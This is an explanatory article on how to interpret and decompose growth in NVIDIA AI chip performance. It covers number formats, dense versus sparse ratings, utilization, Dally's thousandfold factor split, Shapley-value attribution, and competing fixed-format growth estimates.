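# Splitting gains in AI chip performance among number formats, chip design, memory and utilization

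## What does a chip's headline speed measure?

AI chips are processors for training and running neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video games, but the chips also suit AI because they do thousands of calculations at once. The American company NVIDIA designs most of the GPUs in AI data centers, and it advertises each new one with a headline speed, measured in arithmetic operations per second.

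A chip's headline speed depends on how many bits each number takes up, which of the chip's circuits do the work, and sometimes an assumption that half the data are zeros. Two headline speeds can differ in all these ways and still be given in the same unit. Growth figures, such as the often-repeated claim that AI chips have become a thousand times faster in a decade, may therefore compare speeds that differ in these ways. Forecasts of how much computing power AI developers will have start from figures of this kind.

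### The arithmetic of a neural network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products to make a new list. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each output has its own 1,000 weights, one for each input. The layer therefore holds a million weights, and processing each list takes a million multiplications and about as many additions.

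Programs usually process many lists together. With 500 lists as the rows of one grid and the weights in another, processing them all is a single matrix multiplication, which takes 2 × 500 × 1,000 × 1,000 operations, or one billion. In general, multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix takes about 2mkn operations. Networks also need some exponentials and divisions, but matrix multiplication makes up "the vast majority" of the computation, according to NVIDIA's article on its Blackwell Ultra chip.

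The formula includes a 2 because makers count each multiply-accumulate as two floating-point operations. In that single step, a chip does a multiplication and the addition that nearly always uses its result. A floating-point operation is one addition or one multiplication of numbers in the format described below. A trillion of them per second is one teraFLOPS, and a thousand trillion is one petaFLOPS.

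### Bits, exponents and mantissas

A chip stores each value in a fixed number of bits, and the number format defines what each bit means. Floating point works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the scale, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, hold the digits. Apart from a few special cases, the value is ±1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − a fixed offset). Adding exponent bits widens the range of sizes a format can cover, while adding mantissa bits makes the steps between neighboring values finer.

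FP32, the 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, which give about seven decimal digits of precision. BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits but cuts the mantissa to 7, so it covers the same range with only two or three digits. FP16 also has 16 bits, with 5 for the exponent and 10 for the mantissa. The most common FP8 layout has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits.

FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, so it can represent only fifteen values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVIDIA makes this coarse format usable by giving each block of 16 values a shared scale factor and adding a second scale factor for the whole matrix.

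Numbers with fewer bits take less memory, and the circuits that multiply them take less chip area, so a designer can fit more circuits on a chip. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nvidia's products from 2007 to 2025.

### Matrix units and memory

A GPU's ordinary arithmetic circuits, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, each do one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. With the V100 in 2017, NVIDIA added a matrix unit called the Tensor Core, which multiplies two small matrices and adds a third in a single instruction. The first version worked on 4-by-4 blocks, which took 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, and later versions work on larger blocks. Matrix units also save energy because the chip handles fewer instructions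 for the same arithmetic.

A GPU keeps its weights and data in separate memory beside the processor, and they have to be moved from there to those circuits. The large AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that connection can carry per second. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory and moves 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. The arithmetic rating is a poor guide to speed when a workload is limited by memory.

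### From peak speed to a forecast

A chip's headline speed is calculated by multiplication rather than measured with a test program. The H100 groups its circuits into 132 identical blocks. In 16-bit formats, each block's matrix units do 2,048 multiply-accumulates per clock tick, according to NVIDIA engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024) in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*. These units run at up to 1.83 billion ticks per second. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the peak is 132 × 2,048 × 2 × 1.83 billion, or 989 trillion operations per second. Each block also has 128 ordinary cores, which run at up to 1.98 billion ticks per second, so their peak is 132 × 128 × 2 × 1.98 billion, or 67 trillion.

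These figures hold only if every unit has work on every tick at the top clock speed. Real programs fall short of that. Del Sozzo and colleagues use peak ratings anyway, because makers compute them the same way for every product, while no single benchmark has results for GPUs across the whole period. That is a fair reason for comparing chips by their peaks. It gives no license to treat the peak as work done, and the relation between the two is:

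> delivered throughput = peak throughput in a stated format × share of peak achieved

*Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a report from the research group Epoch AI, puts the share of a chip's headline speed achieved in training between 20% and 70%. A common measure of this share is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which counts only the arithmetic the model strictly needs.

Both terms on the right-hand side must refer to the same number format. An H100 that reaches 40% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second delivers about 396 trillion. That is 20% of its FP8 peak and 10% of the largest number on its specification page.

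Forecasters then need only a count of chips and a length of time:

> total compute = number of chips × throughput per chip × time

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 396 trillion operations per second each performs roughly 3 × 10^25 operations. A forecaster who kept the 40% utilization but applied it to the largest printed rating, 3,958 trillion, would get 1.2 × 10^26, four times the correct total, and would not catch the mistake by checking the units.

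### Dense and sparse ratings

That largest number is a sparse rating. Since the A100 of 2020, NVIDIA's matrix units have been able to skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, in which every group of four neighboring values contains at least two zeros. The chip then does half the multiplications, but NVIDIA counts all of them, which doubles the rating. Ordinary data don't follow this pattern, so a developer normally has to force a network's weights into it, and often has to train the network further to recover lost accuracy. The dense rating, for data without the pattern, is safer for comparing chips.

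NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, may narrow the gap. NVIDIA says the chip compresses some of a language model's intermediate results into the pattern while the model runs. ServeTheHome (2026), a hardware news site, reports NVIDIA's claim that most models need no changes to benefit. Even if that is true, it does not make the sparse ratings of older chips more realistic.

The labels are easy to miss. On its product page, NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second in FP8, with an asterisk beside the format. In an earlier H100 data sheet, which gives the figure as 4,000, NVIDIA (2024) explains that the rating assumes sparsity and that the speed is half without it. Tirumala and Wong presented Blackwell, the generation after the H100, as a "20 PetaFLOPS FP4" chip and did not mention sparsity. NVIDIA's data sheet (2026) also lists 20, with a footnote giving the dense figure, which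 excludes sparsity, as 10.

### Nine chips on one scale

The table gives dense peaks in trillions of operations per second. The last column lists NVIDIA's published sparse ratings so readers can recognize them elsewhere.

| Chip | Year on sale | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) | Dies | Sparse ratings in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 (FP16) | – | – | 0.73 | 300 | 1 | – |
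| V100 | 2017 | 125 (FP16) | – | – | 0.9 | 300 | 1 | – |
| A100, 80 GB | 2020 | 312 | – | – | 2.0 | 400 | 1 | BF16 624 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 3.35 | 700 | 1 | BF16 1,979; FP8 3,958 |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 4.8 | 700 | 1 | BF16 1,979; FP8 3,958 |
| H20 | 2024 | 148 | 296 | – | 4.0 | 400 or 500 | 1 | – |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 7.7 | 1,000 | 2 | BF16 4,500; FP8 9,000; FP4 18,000 |
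| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | about 7.8 | about 1,100 | 2 | FP8 9,000; FP4 18,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 19.2 | 1,800 to 2,300 | 2 | FP4 50,000 |

A dash means the chip has no peak in that format or NVIDIA publishes no sparse rating for it. The P100 and V100 came out before NVIDIA supported BF16, so their rows show FP16, also a 16-bit format. The H100's die (a single piece of silicon) is already close to the largest that chip-printing machines can expose at once, so from the B200 onward NVIDIA joins two dies and sells the pair as one GPU. "One chip" in a forecast therefore means about twice as much silicon after 2024 as before.

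Most rows use the version of each chip that NVIDIA sells in eight-GPU servers. The choice of version matters most for Blackwell. In NVIDIA's data sheet, the B200 for 72-GPU racks is about 11% faster than the server version and draws up to 1,200 watts.

The H200 is an H100 with better memory. NVIDIA lists the same arithmetic ratings for both chips but 43% more bandwidth for the H200. The H20 is a cut-down H100 built for the Chinese market to fit US export rules, which rate a chip by its Total Processing Performance, the product of its dense peak and its bit width. The H20's row is less certain than its neighbors because it rests on secondhand sources. arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023) lists its power as 500 watts, while TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists 400. The two sources agree on the bandwidth,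 and the arithmetic figures are consistent with each other.

On the page for its eight-GPU B300 server, NVIDIA labels the FP4 ratings as sparse and dense but gives the FP8 rating, 72 petaFLOPS or 9 per GPU, without either label. The 9 must be sparse, because the company's Blackwell Ultra article lists 5 dense and 10 sparse for the slightly faster rack version. *NVIDIA B300*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, confirms that the chip's FP8 and BF16 speeds stay at B200 levels. The power figure is an estimate by Del Sozzo and colleagues.

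A comparison table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* also mixes dense and sparse figures. It lists FP8 speed as 4.5 petaFLOPS (dense) for the B200 and 10 petaFLOPS (sparse) for the B300, so a reader would think the speed had more than doubled when it had hardly changed.

NVIDIA labels Rubin's 50 petaFLOPS "inference" rating as sparse and its 35 petaFLOPS "training" rating as dense. The sparse rating is 1.4 times the dense one, so halving a sparse rating no longer gives the dense rating. Halving doesn't work for the B300's FP4 ratings either.

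Rubin's other figures have changed. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA advertised memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second in 2025 and later aimed for 22, but memory suppliers struggled to reach that speed. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 terabytes per second. The company first announced 1,800 watts per GPU, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cites an unofficial report of 2,300 watts.

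Sometimes the systems being compared contain different numbers of chips too. NVIDIA advertises "70x more AI FLOPS" for its Blackwell Ultra rack over an H100 server. The rack holds 72 GPUs and the server holds 8, which accounts for a factor of nine. The remaining factor of seven to eight matches the ratio of the new chip's dense FP4 peak to the old chip's dense FP8 peak.

### One H100, many speeds

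A single chip can have several headline speeds. An H100 does 67 trillion operations per second in FP32 on its ordinary cores. Its matrix units do 495 trillion in TF32, an NVIDIA format that keeps FP32's range but multiplies with a shorter mantissa. They do 989 trillion in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8, or 3,958 trillion in FP8 with the sparse pattern.

The highest speed is 59 times the lowest. The first step, a factor of about 7.4, combines the move to matrix units with a shorter mantissa, and each of the other three steps doubles the speed. Epoch AI cautions against crediting such speedups to the formats alone, because NVIDIA probably also optimized the H100 for the formats that AI developers use.

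All of these ratings are correct for the same chip, and the choice among them can affect a comparison more than any real difference between generations. Rubin's dense FP4 peak of 35,000 trillion operations per second is 522 times the H100's speed if the H100 is rated at 67 trillion, and about 9 times if it is rated at 3,958 trillion.

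## How can a thousandfold gain be split into factors?

The thousandfold figure comes from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, at Hot Chips, a conference for chip engineers. Dally charted the speed of single NVIDIA GPUs over about ten years. It rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Dally rounded the ratio, 1,015, to 1,000 and named four factors that multiply to that number.

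| Factor | Gain | Doublings | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number representation (fewer bits per value) | 16x | 4.0 | 40% |
| Complex instructions (more arithmetic per instruction) | 12.5x | 3.6 | 37% |
| Process (newer manufacturing technology) | 2.5x | 1.3 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2x | 1.0 | 10% |
| All four | 1,000x | 10.0 | 100% |

Dally titled the chart "inference performance" (inference means running a trained network), but every point on it is a peak rating. The axis is labeled "Int 8 TOPS" (trillions of 8-bit integer operations per second), but the K20X's figure is for FP32 and the H100's is its sparse FP8 rating. Using the H100's dense rating instead, the gain is about 500-fold.

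### From factors to shares

Factors that multiply can't be given fixed percentages of the total gain, because the amount each one adds depends on the order in which they are applied. Sparsity doubles the rating whenever it is applied. If it had come first, it would have added about 4 trillion operations per second to the K20X's rating. Because it came last, it adds 2,000 trillion, which is half of the H100's rating.

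Logarithms remove this difficulty because they turn a product into a sum:

> share of a factor = log(factor) ÷ log(total gain)

A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings. Number representation contributes a 16-fold gain, which is four doublings, or 40% of the total. Process contributes 1.3 doublings.

Writers who skip this step can make large errors. *There's a new law going on*, an otherwise careful newsletter article in The Chip Letter, credits process with "only 1/40" of the thousandfold improvement. Dividing the process factor of 2.5 by 1,000 gives 1/400, not 1/40, and even that fraction means little, because the four factors add up to 33, not 1,000. On the logarithmic scale, process accounts for more than an eighth of the gain.

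Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* makes a different mistake by attributing the 12.5x to the H100's mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. This credits the whole instruction factor to number formats and raises their share from 40% to 77%.

### Huang's law

Dally's chart illustrates what NVIDIA calls Huang's law, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The name plays on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches in a chip) doubles about every two years. In a 2018 keynote, Huang said that NVIDIA's GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold for Moore's law, and spoke of "a new law". Tekla Perry (2018) named it in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*. Perry reports that Huang wanted to count advances in chip architecture, interconnects, memory and algorithms as well as circuits.

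The definition has since changed from a claim about the running time of scientific programs to a claim about peak ratings in ever smaller formats. The Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims wrote in 2020 that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years", according to The Chip Letter. Mims based this on a figure from Dally, a 317-fold gain between 2012 and 2020, which is more than a doubling every year. NVIDIA's own version, in Merritt's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, is that GPUs will double AI performance every year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to comparing ratings across different formats, which yields nearly double the growth they find.

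Dally's list of causes has changed too. In slides for a 2021 talk at the MLSys conference, he attributed the 317-fold gain to number representation, complex instructions and process, but did not say how much each contributed. He did not list sparsity, although the chart ended with the A100's sparse rating of 1,248 trillion operations per second. He added sparsity as a fourth factor in 2023 and included a fifth factor a year later.

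A figure of 5,000x, also cited now, comes from that later version. Dally (2024) presented it in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* at a US National Academies workshop on the electricity use of data centers. The chart now ends with the B200 at 20,000 trillion operations per second, its sparse FP4 rating. Dally listed 32x for number representation, 12.5x for complex instructions, 3x for process, 2x for sparsity and 2x for die size. These multiply to 4,800x, close to the actual ratio of 5,076. Die size is on the list because the B200 joins two dies. "We kind of cheated a little bit," Dally said of this in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) in Singapore.

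In the same talk, Dally explained where the format factor comes from. Multiplying two numbers by hand means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other. A chip does much the same with bits, so the energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the bit count. Going from 32 bits to 16 cuts the energy to a quarter, and going from 16 to 8 cuts it to a quarter again, for a combined factor of 16. Dally then counted "almost 4x" for the step to 4 bits. That would bring the total to nearly 64, but he gave it as 32.

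If number representation counted as 64x instead of 32x, the five factors would multiply to 9,600x, almost twice the real gain of 5,000x. The product comes close to the real gain only if the last reduction in bits counts as 2x, which is about how much a chip's peak rating rises when the bits halve. The number representation factor is therefore part energy saving and part rise in rated speed.

### The same gain from the data sheets

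A chip's peak throughput is the number of processor blocks times the clock speed times the operations each block does per clock tick, with further doublings for FP8 and sparsity. Anyone with data sheets for two chips can therefore split the gain from one to the other into these factors without judging what caused it.

*Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* (NVIDIA, 2013) lists 2,688 cores and a clock of 732 million ticks per second for the K20X. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists 14 blocks, so each block has 192 cores, which together do 384 operations per tick. The chip can therefore do 14 × 384 × 732 million, or 3.935 trillion, operations per second.

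The H100's terms are those that multiply to give its 16-bit peak: 132 blocks, 4,096 operations per block per tick, and 1.83 billion ticks per second. NVIDIA's white paper gives preliminary, rounded peaks of 1,000 trillion operations per second for 16-bit formats and 4,000 trillion for sparse FP8. These imply a clock of about 1.85 billion ticks per second, 1% above the 1.83 billion that fits the final ratings. Dally uses the rounded 4,000 trillion, and the final rating is 3,958 trillion.

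| Term | K20X | H100 | Ratio | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor blocks | 14 | 132 | 9.4 | 32.5% |
| Clock (billion ticks per second) | 0.732 | 1.83 | 2.5 | 13.3% |
| Operations per block per tick | 384 in FP32 | 4,096 in FP16 | 10.7 | 34.2% |
| FP8 in place of FP16 | – | – | 2 | 10.0% |
| Sparsity | – | – | 2 | 10.0% |
| Peak (trillion per second) | 3.935 | 3,958 | 1,006 | 100% |

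Both splits reproduce the total and agree about sparsity, but they agree on little else. In the second split, nearly a third of the gain comes from having more processor blocks, a cause that Dally does not mention. Both tables contain a factor of 2.5, but this is a coincidence. In the second table it is a ratio of clock speeds, while Dally's process factor stands for something else, as explained below.

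The splits differ most in how they treat number formats. Dally gives formats 16x. The data-sheet table gives them 2x, because its third row includes the earlier step from 32 bits to 16. The K20X had no faster 16-bit mode, so its FP32 rate has to serve as the starting point. Using the rule that halving the bits doubles the peak, one could split that row's 10.7x into 2 × 5.3 and raise the factor for formats to 4x. Smaller numbers get 40%, 20% or 10% of the credit, depending on whether their factor is 16x, 4x or 2x, and no measurement of the two chips can decide among these answers.

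Analysts who start from other variables rank the causes differently. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) uses data on more than 4,000 products and ranks rising clock frequency as the most important cause of GPU progress, followed by die size and power. From the K20X to the H100, however, higher clock frequency accounted for only 1.3 of the ten doublings. The study predates the A100 and compares GPUs with CPUs by their 32-bit speed, which excludes any gain from smaller number formats.

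### Where the extra transistors went

The K20X's chip has 7.1 billion transistors on 551 square millimeters, according to the comparison table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. The H100 has 80 billion on 814 square millimeters. The transistor count rose elevenfold because the die is 1.5x larger and packs transistors 7.6x more densely. Dally's four factors don't list this increase separately. It would most naturally fall under process, but he attributes only 2.5x to process.

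The reason is that Dally credits process with its gain in performance per watt, as he said in the Singapore talk. He put that gain at 3x from 28 nanometers to 4, rather than the sevenfold that the names of the manufacturing generations suggest. He also noted that the spacing of the wires on a chip shrank by slightly less than 3x. Shrinking by almost three in both directions makes room for up to nine times as many transistors, which is in line with the 7.6x increase between the two chips.

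Dally's split includes most of the transistor growth in other factors. A matrix instruction that does 64 multiply-accumulates at once is useful only if the chip has enough multipliers to carry them out, and those multipliers take transistors. Smaller number formats reduce the number of transistors each multiplier needs, but the H100 also has far more multipliers than the K20X could have held.

One argument for splitting the gain this way is that cooling limits how much power a chip can use. If power is the binding limit, extra transistors don't help until each operation takes less energy, so the credit should go to whatever lowered the energy. But then the factors should multiply to the gain per watt, which is about 340 rather than 1,000, because the K20X draws 235 watts and the H100 draws 700. Dally's 2023 list has no factor for this threefold rise in power.

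The 2024 slides have the same problem. In them, Dally put the efficiency gain at 1,250x, separately from the 5,000x gain in speed. His factors other than die size multiply to 2,400, almost twice the efficiency gain, so they cannot all be energy savings measured in the same way.

It would be equally correct to start with the number of transistors. The thousandfold gain is an 11.3-fold increase in transistors multiplied by an 89-fold increase in rated throughput per transistor. On a logarithmic scale, transistors then account for 35% of the gain, compared with 13% for the process line in Dally's split.

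### Why the order of changes matters

The data-sheet terms multiply exactly. Doubling the clock doubles peak performance however many blocks a chip has, so the order of the changes doesn't affect the split. The only choice is which terms to use. Energy is harder to split because each instruction's total is a sum of the energy for the arithmetic and the energy for fetching and decoding the instruction.

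Dally's slides contain enough numbers for a small example, all for an older 45-nanometer process. A 32-bit multiply-accumulate takes 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a 16-bit one takes 1.5. Handling an instruction takes about 30. Now make two changes: switch from 32 bits to 16, and let each instruction do 64 multiply-accumulates instead of one. For simplicity, the arithmetic costs the same inside the larger instruction. The energy per multiply-accumulate is:

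> energy = arithmetic + 30 ÷ multiply-accumulates per instruction

| Picojoules per multiply-accumulate | 1 per instruction | 64 per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 34.6 | 5.07 |
| 16-bit | 31.5 | 1.97 |

Together the two changes cut the energy by a factor of 17.6. If the smaller format comes first, it cuts the energy by a factor of only 1.1, because the 30 picojoules of overhead are much larger than the energy used for arithmetic. The larger instruction then cuts it by a factor of 16. If the larger instruction comes first, it cuts the energy by a factor of 6.8, and the smaller format then cuts it by a factor of 2.6. The format's share of the logarithm of the total gain is therefore 3% when it comes first and 33% when it comes second.

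Splitting the gain in historical order makes each factor's share depend on which change happened to come first. NVIDIA put 16-bit arithmetic into its hardware in 2016 and matrix units in 2017. For these two changes, the historical order gives the number format a 3% share, but its share would have been about ten times that if the matrix units had come first.

### Averaging over every order

A standard remedy is to try every order and take the average. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group whose members contribute jointly, and the result is known as the Shapley value. For a gain made up of factors, the rule is:

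> credit of a factor = average, over all orders, of the rise in log(gain) when that factor joins

The example has two orders, so the format's credit is the average of log 1.1 and log 2.6, which is a factor of 1.68. The larger instruction gets a factor of 10.45. Their product is again 17.6, and the shares are 18% and 82%. The credits always add up to the whole, and no factor gets more credit because of its position in a particular order.

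The calculation requires the gain for every combination of the factors' old and new versions. Two factors have four combinations, and the energy figures cover them all. Five factors have 32, most of which describe chips that never existed, such as a K20X with FP8 matrix units, so an analyst would have to model their speeds.

Some of the orders are also impossible. NVIDIA's sparsity feature and FP8 on the H100 both work inside the matrix units, so neither can come before them. An average over all orders still includes these cases. An analyst can leave them out, but that is a further choice that shifts credit between the factors.

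The result also depends on how the factors are listed. If the 64-fold instruction were counted as two independent eightfold improvements, the format's share would fall from 18.1% to 17.5%, although the chip would be the same. This shift is small, but the Shapley value can't be used to settle the larger choice between Dally's terms and those of the data sheets, because it only divides credit among factors already on the list.

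### What would have happened without a factor?

All these splits are accounting identities, because the analyst chose factors that multiply to the total. A causal claim, by contrast, is about a chip that nobody built. For example, claiming that the manufacturing process caused only a 2.5x gain means claiming that an H100 made in a 28-nanometer factory would be 2.5 times slower, with a sparse FP8 rating of about 1,600 trillion operations per second.

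The transistor counts make that hard to believe. At the K20X's density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,200 square millimeters, more than seven times the area of the H100's die, which is already near the size limit. More experience with the same process would not have closed the gap, since NVIDIA's M40, a 28-nanometer chip from 2015, packed its transistors only about 3% more densely than the K20X.

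A 28-nanometer die of the H100's size would hold roughly 10.5 billion transistors. If speed fell in proportion, the rating would be about 520 trillion, a third of what the 2.5x suggests. This estimate is also rough, because designers with so few transistors would have dropped circuits that AI doesn't need, or joined several dies as they later did for the B200. Neither split shows how much speed this would have preserved, since that depends on engineering choices.

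This distinction lies behind a dispute over Huang's law. Joel Hruska of the technology site ExtremeTech argued in 2020 that the law cannot exist independently of Moore's law. The Chip Letter replies that it depends on Moore's law only in part, and that progress without better manufacturing would have been slower but still dramatic. Dally's three factors other than manufacturing multiply to 400, but that figure includes gains that needed the extra transistors, so it doesn't refute Hruska. His point doesn't show that manufacturing deserves most of the credit, however, because the transistors would have done much less for AI if NVIDIA had used them for more FP32 cores.

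Smaller formats raise the same difficulty, because part of their gain comes from outside the chip. NVIDIA could benefit from FP16 and FP8 only because researchers found that neural networks give equally accurate answers with less precise numbers, as StatNano (2023) notes in a report on Dally's talk. Neither split includes a term for that discovery. Without it, the H100's 8-bit circuits would have been little use for AI, and NVIDIA would presumably have used the space for something else.

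A claim about how much of the gain one factor caused therefore needs to state the alternative, such as chips made without newer factories, without research on precision, or without matrix units but with the same transistor and power budget. The factors estimated this way need not multiply to 1,000, because removing one cause can also remove part of the gain listed under another. For example, a chip maker cut off from newer factories loses both the lower energy per operation and the denser transistors, although Dally's split lists only the first.

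## How fast do chips improve when the number format is held fixed?

Comparing chips in a single number format, year after year, is one way to avoid the dispute over credit. The yearly rise in peak throughput measured this way is called fixed-format growth. It excludes gains from shorter numbers but includes those from matrix units, extra silicon and extra power.

Two research groups have published estimates of how fast chips improve at 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI finds 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues find 62%. After ten years, chips would be 22 times faster at the first rate and 127 times faster at the second. Both groups use manufacturers' peak performance ratings, so the gap must come from how they select and combine those ratings.

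### Fitting a line to logarithms

If a quantity grows by a fixed percentage each year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore take the natural logarithm of each chip's peak and fit a line through the points by least squares. The slope of the line, β, gives the growth rate and the doubling time:

> log(peak) = constant + β × year
>
> yearly growth = e^β − 1
>
> doubling time = log(2) ÷ β

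At 16 bits the slope is 0.484, which means growth of 62.3% a year and a doubling every 1.43 years. The line explains 91% of the variation in the logarithms, but this close fit doesn't show that growth was steady, because a series with one large jump near its middle can also lie close to a line.

| Estimate | Chips | What it compares | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
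| Epoch AI, 2023 | 45 accelerators, 2010–2023 | FP32 on ordinary cores | 35% | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, current | Accelerators from many makers | 16-bit, mostly on ordinary cores | 36% | 2.3 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA data center GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit on the fastest circuits | 51% | 1.67 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same 102 GPUs | 16-bit on the fastest circuits | 62% | 1.43 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The top GPU of each year | 16-bit on the fastest circuits | 69% | 1.32 |
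| Huang's law | 5 NVIDIA chips, 2016–2024 | The smallest format each chip supports | 138% | 0.8 |

The last row is a rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated from a chart in Jensen Huang's 2024 keynote at the Computex trade show. The chart starts with the P100 at 19 trillion operations per second in FP16 and ends with the B200's sparse FP4 rating of 20,000 trillion. Using the B200's dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion instead lowers the annual growth rate from 138% to 82%. Even 82% overstates the usual pace, because it includes the gain from NVIDIA's first matrix units, which came out a year after the P100. From the V100, the first chip with those units, to the B200, the rate is 51%.

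### Which chips count

Epoch AI uses a database of more than 180 accelerators. The database includes any GPU or similar chip that has trained a notable AI model, that a large cloud company rents out for machine learning, or that its maker clearly designed for machine learning. It therefore includes gaming cards such as the GeForce RTX 4070, released in 2023, whose ordinary cores are slightly slower at 16-bit arithmetic than those of the V100, released in 2017. Including slow chips with late release dates makes the fitted trend less steep.

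Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives a lot of weight to devices that AI developers seldom use. They count only NVIDIA's data center GPUs, which have over 90% of that market. Their set still includes small, low-power cards and counts each model once, regardless of how many NVIDIA sold. When they keep only the best chip of each year, growth rises from 62% to 69%.

An older Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years (35% a year) across the whole set and every 2.0 years (41% a year) among the 26 models that researchers used for machine learning. Epoch AI suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories buying more expensive chips over time, which would be a change in spending rather than in technology. The same doubt applies to the yearly leaders in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, because those chips' launch prices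 rose 23% a year, compared with 15% for the full set.

In both tests, the choice of chips changes the rate by six or seven percentage points. The gap between 36% and 62% is 26 points, so something else probably explains most of it.

### One series or two

Epoch AI treats ordinary cores and matrix units as separate series. In 2023 it had data on only eight chips with 16-bit matrix units, and it published an average speedup for them instead of a trend. Those units ran about eight times as fast as the same chips' FP32 cores, a gain that would take about seven years at the FP32 rate of 35% a year. That rate doesn't include the gain from matrix units.

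Del Sozzo and colleagues measure each chip by its fastest circuits, so their 16-bit series switches from ordinary cores to matrix units with the V100 in 2017. They argue that both kinds of circuit belong in one trend because they take up the same limited space on the chip. If a designer gives up some ordinary cores to fit more matrix units, a trend in ordinary cores alone would show that choice as a slowdown.

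Recent chips support this argument. Epoch AI lists the H100 at 67 trillion FP32 operations per second and the B200 at 62 trillion. By that measure, NVIDIA's chips got slower between 2022 and 2024, although the B200 has two dies and more than twice the H100's speed on matrix units.

The series are also hard to keep apart in practice. In its 16-bit series, Epoch AI lists the H100 at about 130 trillion operations per second, the speed of its ordinary cores, but it lists matrix-unit speeds for the B200 (2,200 trillion) and AMD's MI300X (1,300 trillion). The listed speed therefore rises 17-fold from the H100 to the B200, while matrix-unit speed rises only 2.3-fold.

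Epoch AI's 36% therefore doesn't isolate the improvement in ordinary cores, though it may be close to their actual rate. On NVIDIA's flagship chips, the 16-bit speed of those cores rose from 21 trillion operations per second in 2016 to about 130 trillion in 2022, or 35% a year.

### What a single jump does to a growth rate

Pooling also distorts the growth rate, because the regression spreads a one-time jump over the whole period as if it were yearly growth. For example, Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted their 16-bit data twice, once with dense ratings and once with sparse ratings where a chip has them. Using sparse ratings doubles the figures for chips from 2020 onward and leaves earlier figures unchanged. This alone raises the growth rate for 2007 to 2025 from 62% to 73%.

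The arrival of matrix units was a bigger jump. The V100 does 31 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores and 125 trillion on its matrix units, four times as many. If the chips are spread evenly over T years, a jump by a factor J near the middle of the period adds roughly this much to the slope:

> added slope = 1.5 × log(J) ÷ T

A fourfold jump in an 18-year series adds 0.116 to the fitted slope, or about 12% a year. The effect shrinks as the series gets longer. If an analyst repeats the fit in 2035, the same jump will add only about 7% a year, so the pooled growth rate will fall even if chips keep improving at the same pace.

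A second jump comes from the data before 2016. NVIDIA's older chips had no 16-bit circuits, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use their FP32 speeds in the 16-bit series. They argue that those chips could only imitate 16-bit arithmetic in software, so the FP32 rate was the speed users could get. This is reasonable as a history of what buyers could do, but it brings a change of format into a series that is supposed to exclude one.

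On the P100, this jump is about twofold, from about 10.6 trillion operations per second in FP32 to 21 trillion in FP16. From the K20X in 2012 to the P100 in 2016, speed rose 2.7-fold in FP32 and 5.4-fold in the spliced series. By the formula above, a twofold jump adds about 6% a year.

Together, the two jumps amount to a factor of eight and add about 0.173 to the slope. Subtracting that from 0.484 leaves 0.311, or growth of 36% a year. This matches Epoch AI's figure exactly, but partly by luck, since the two groups count different chips and the formula is rough. Still, two changes NVIDIA made in 2016 and 2017 seem to account for most of the disagreement.

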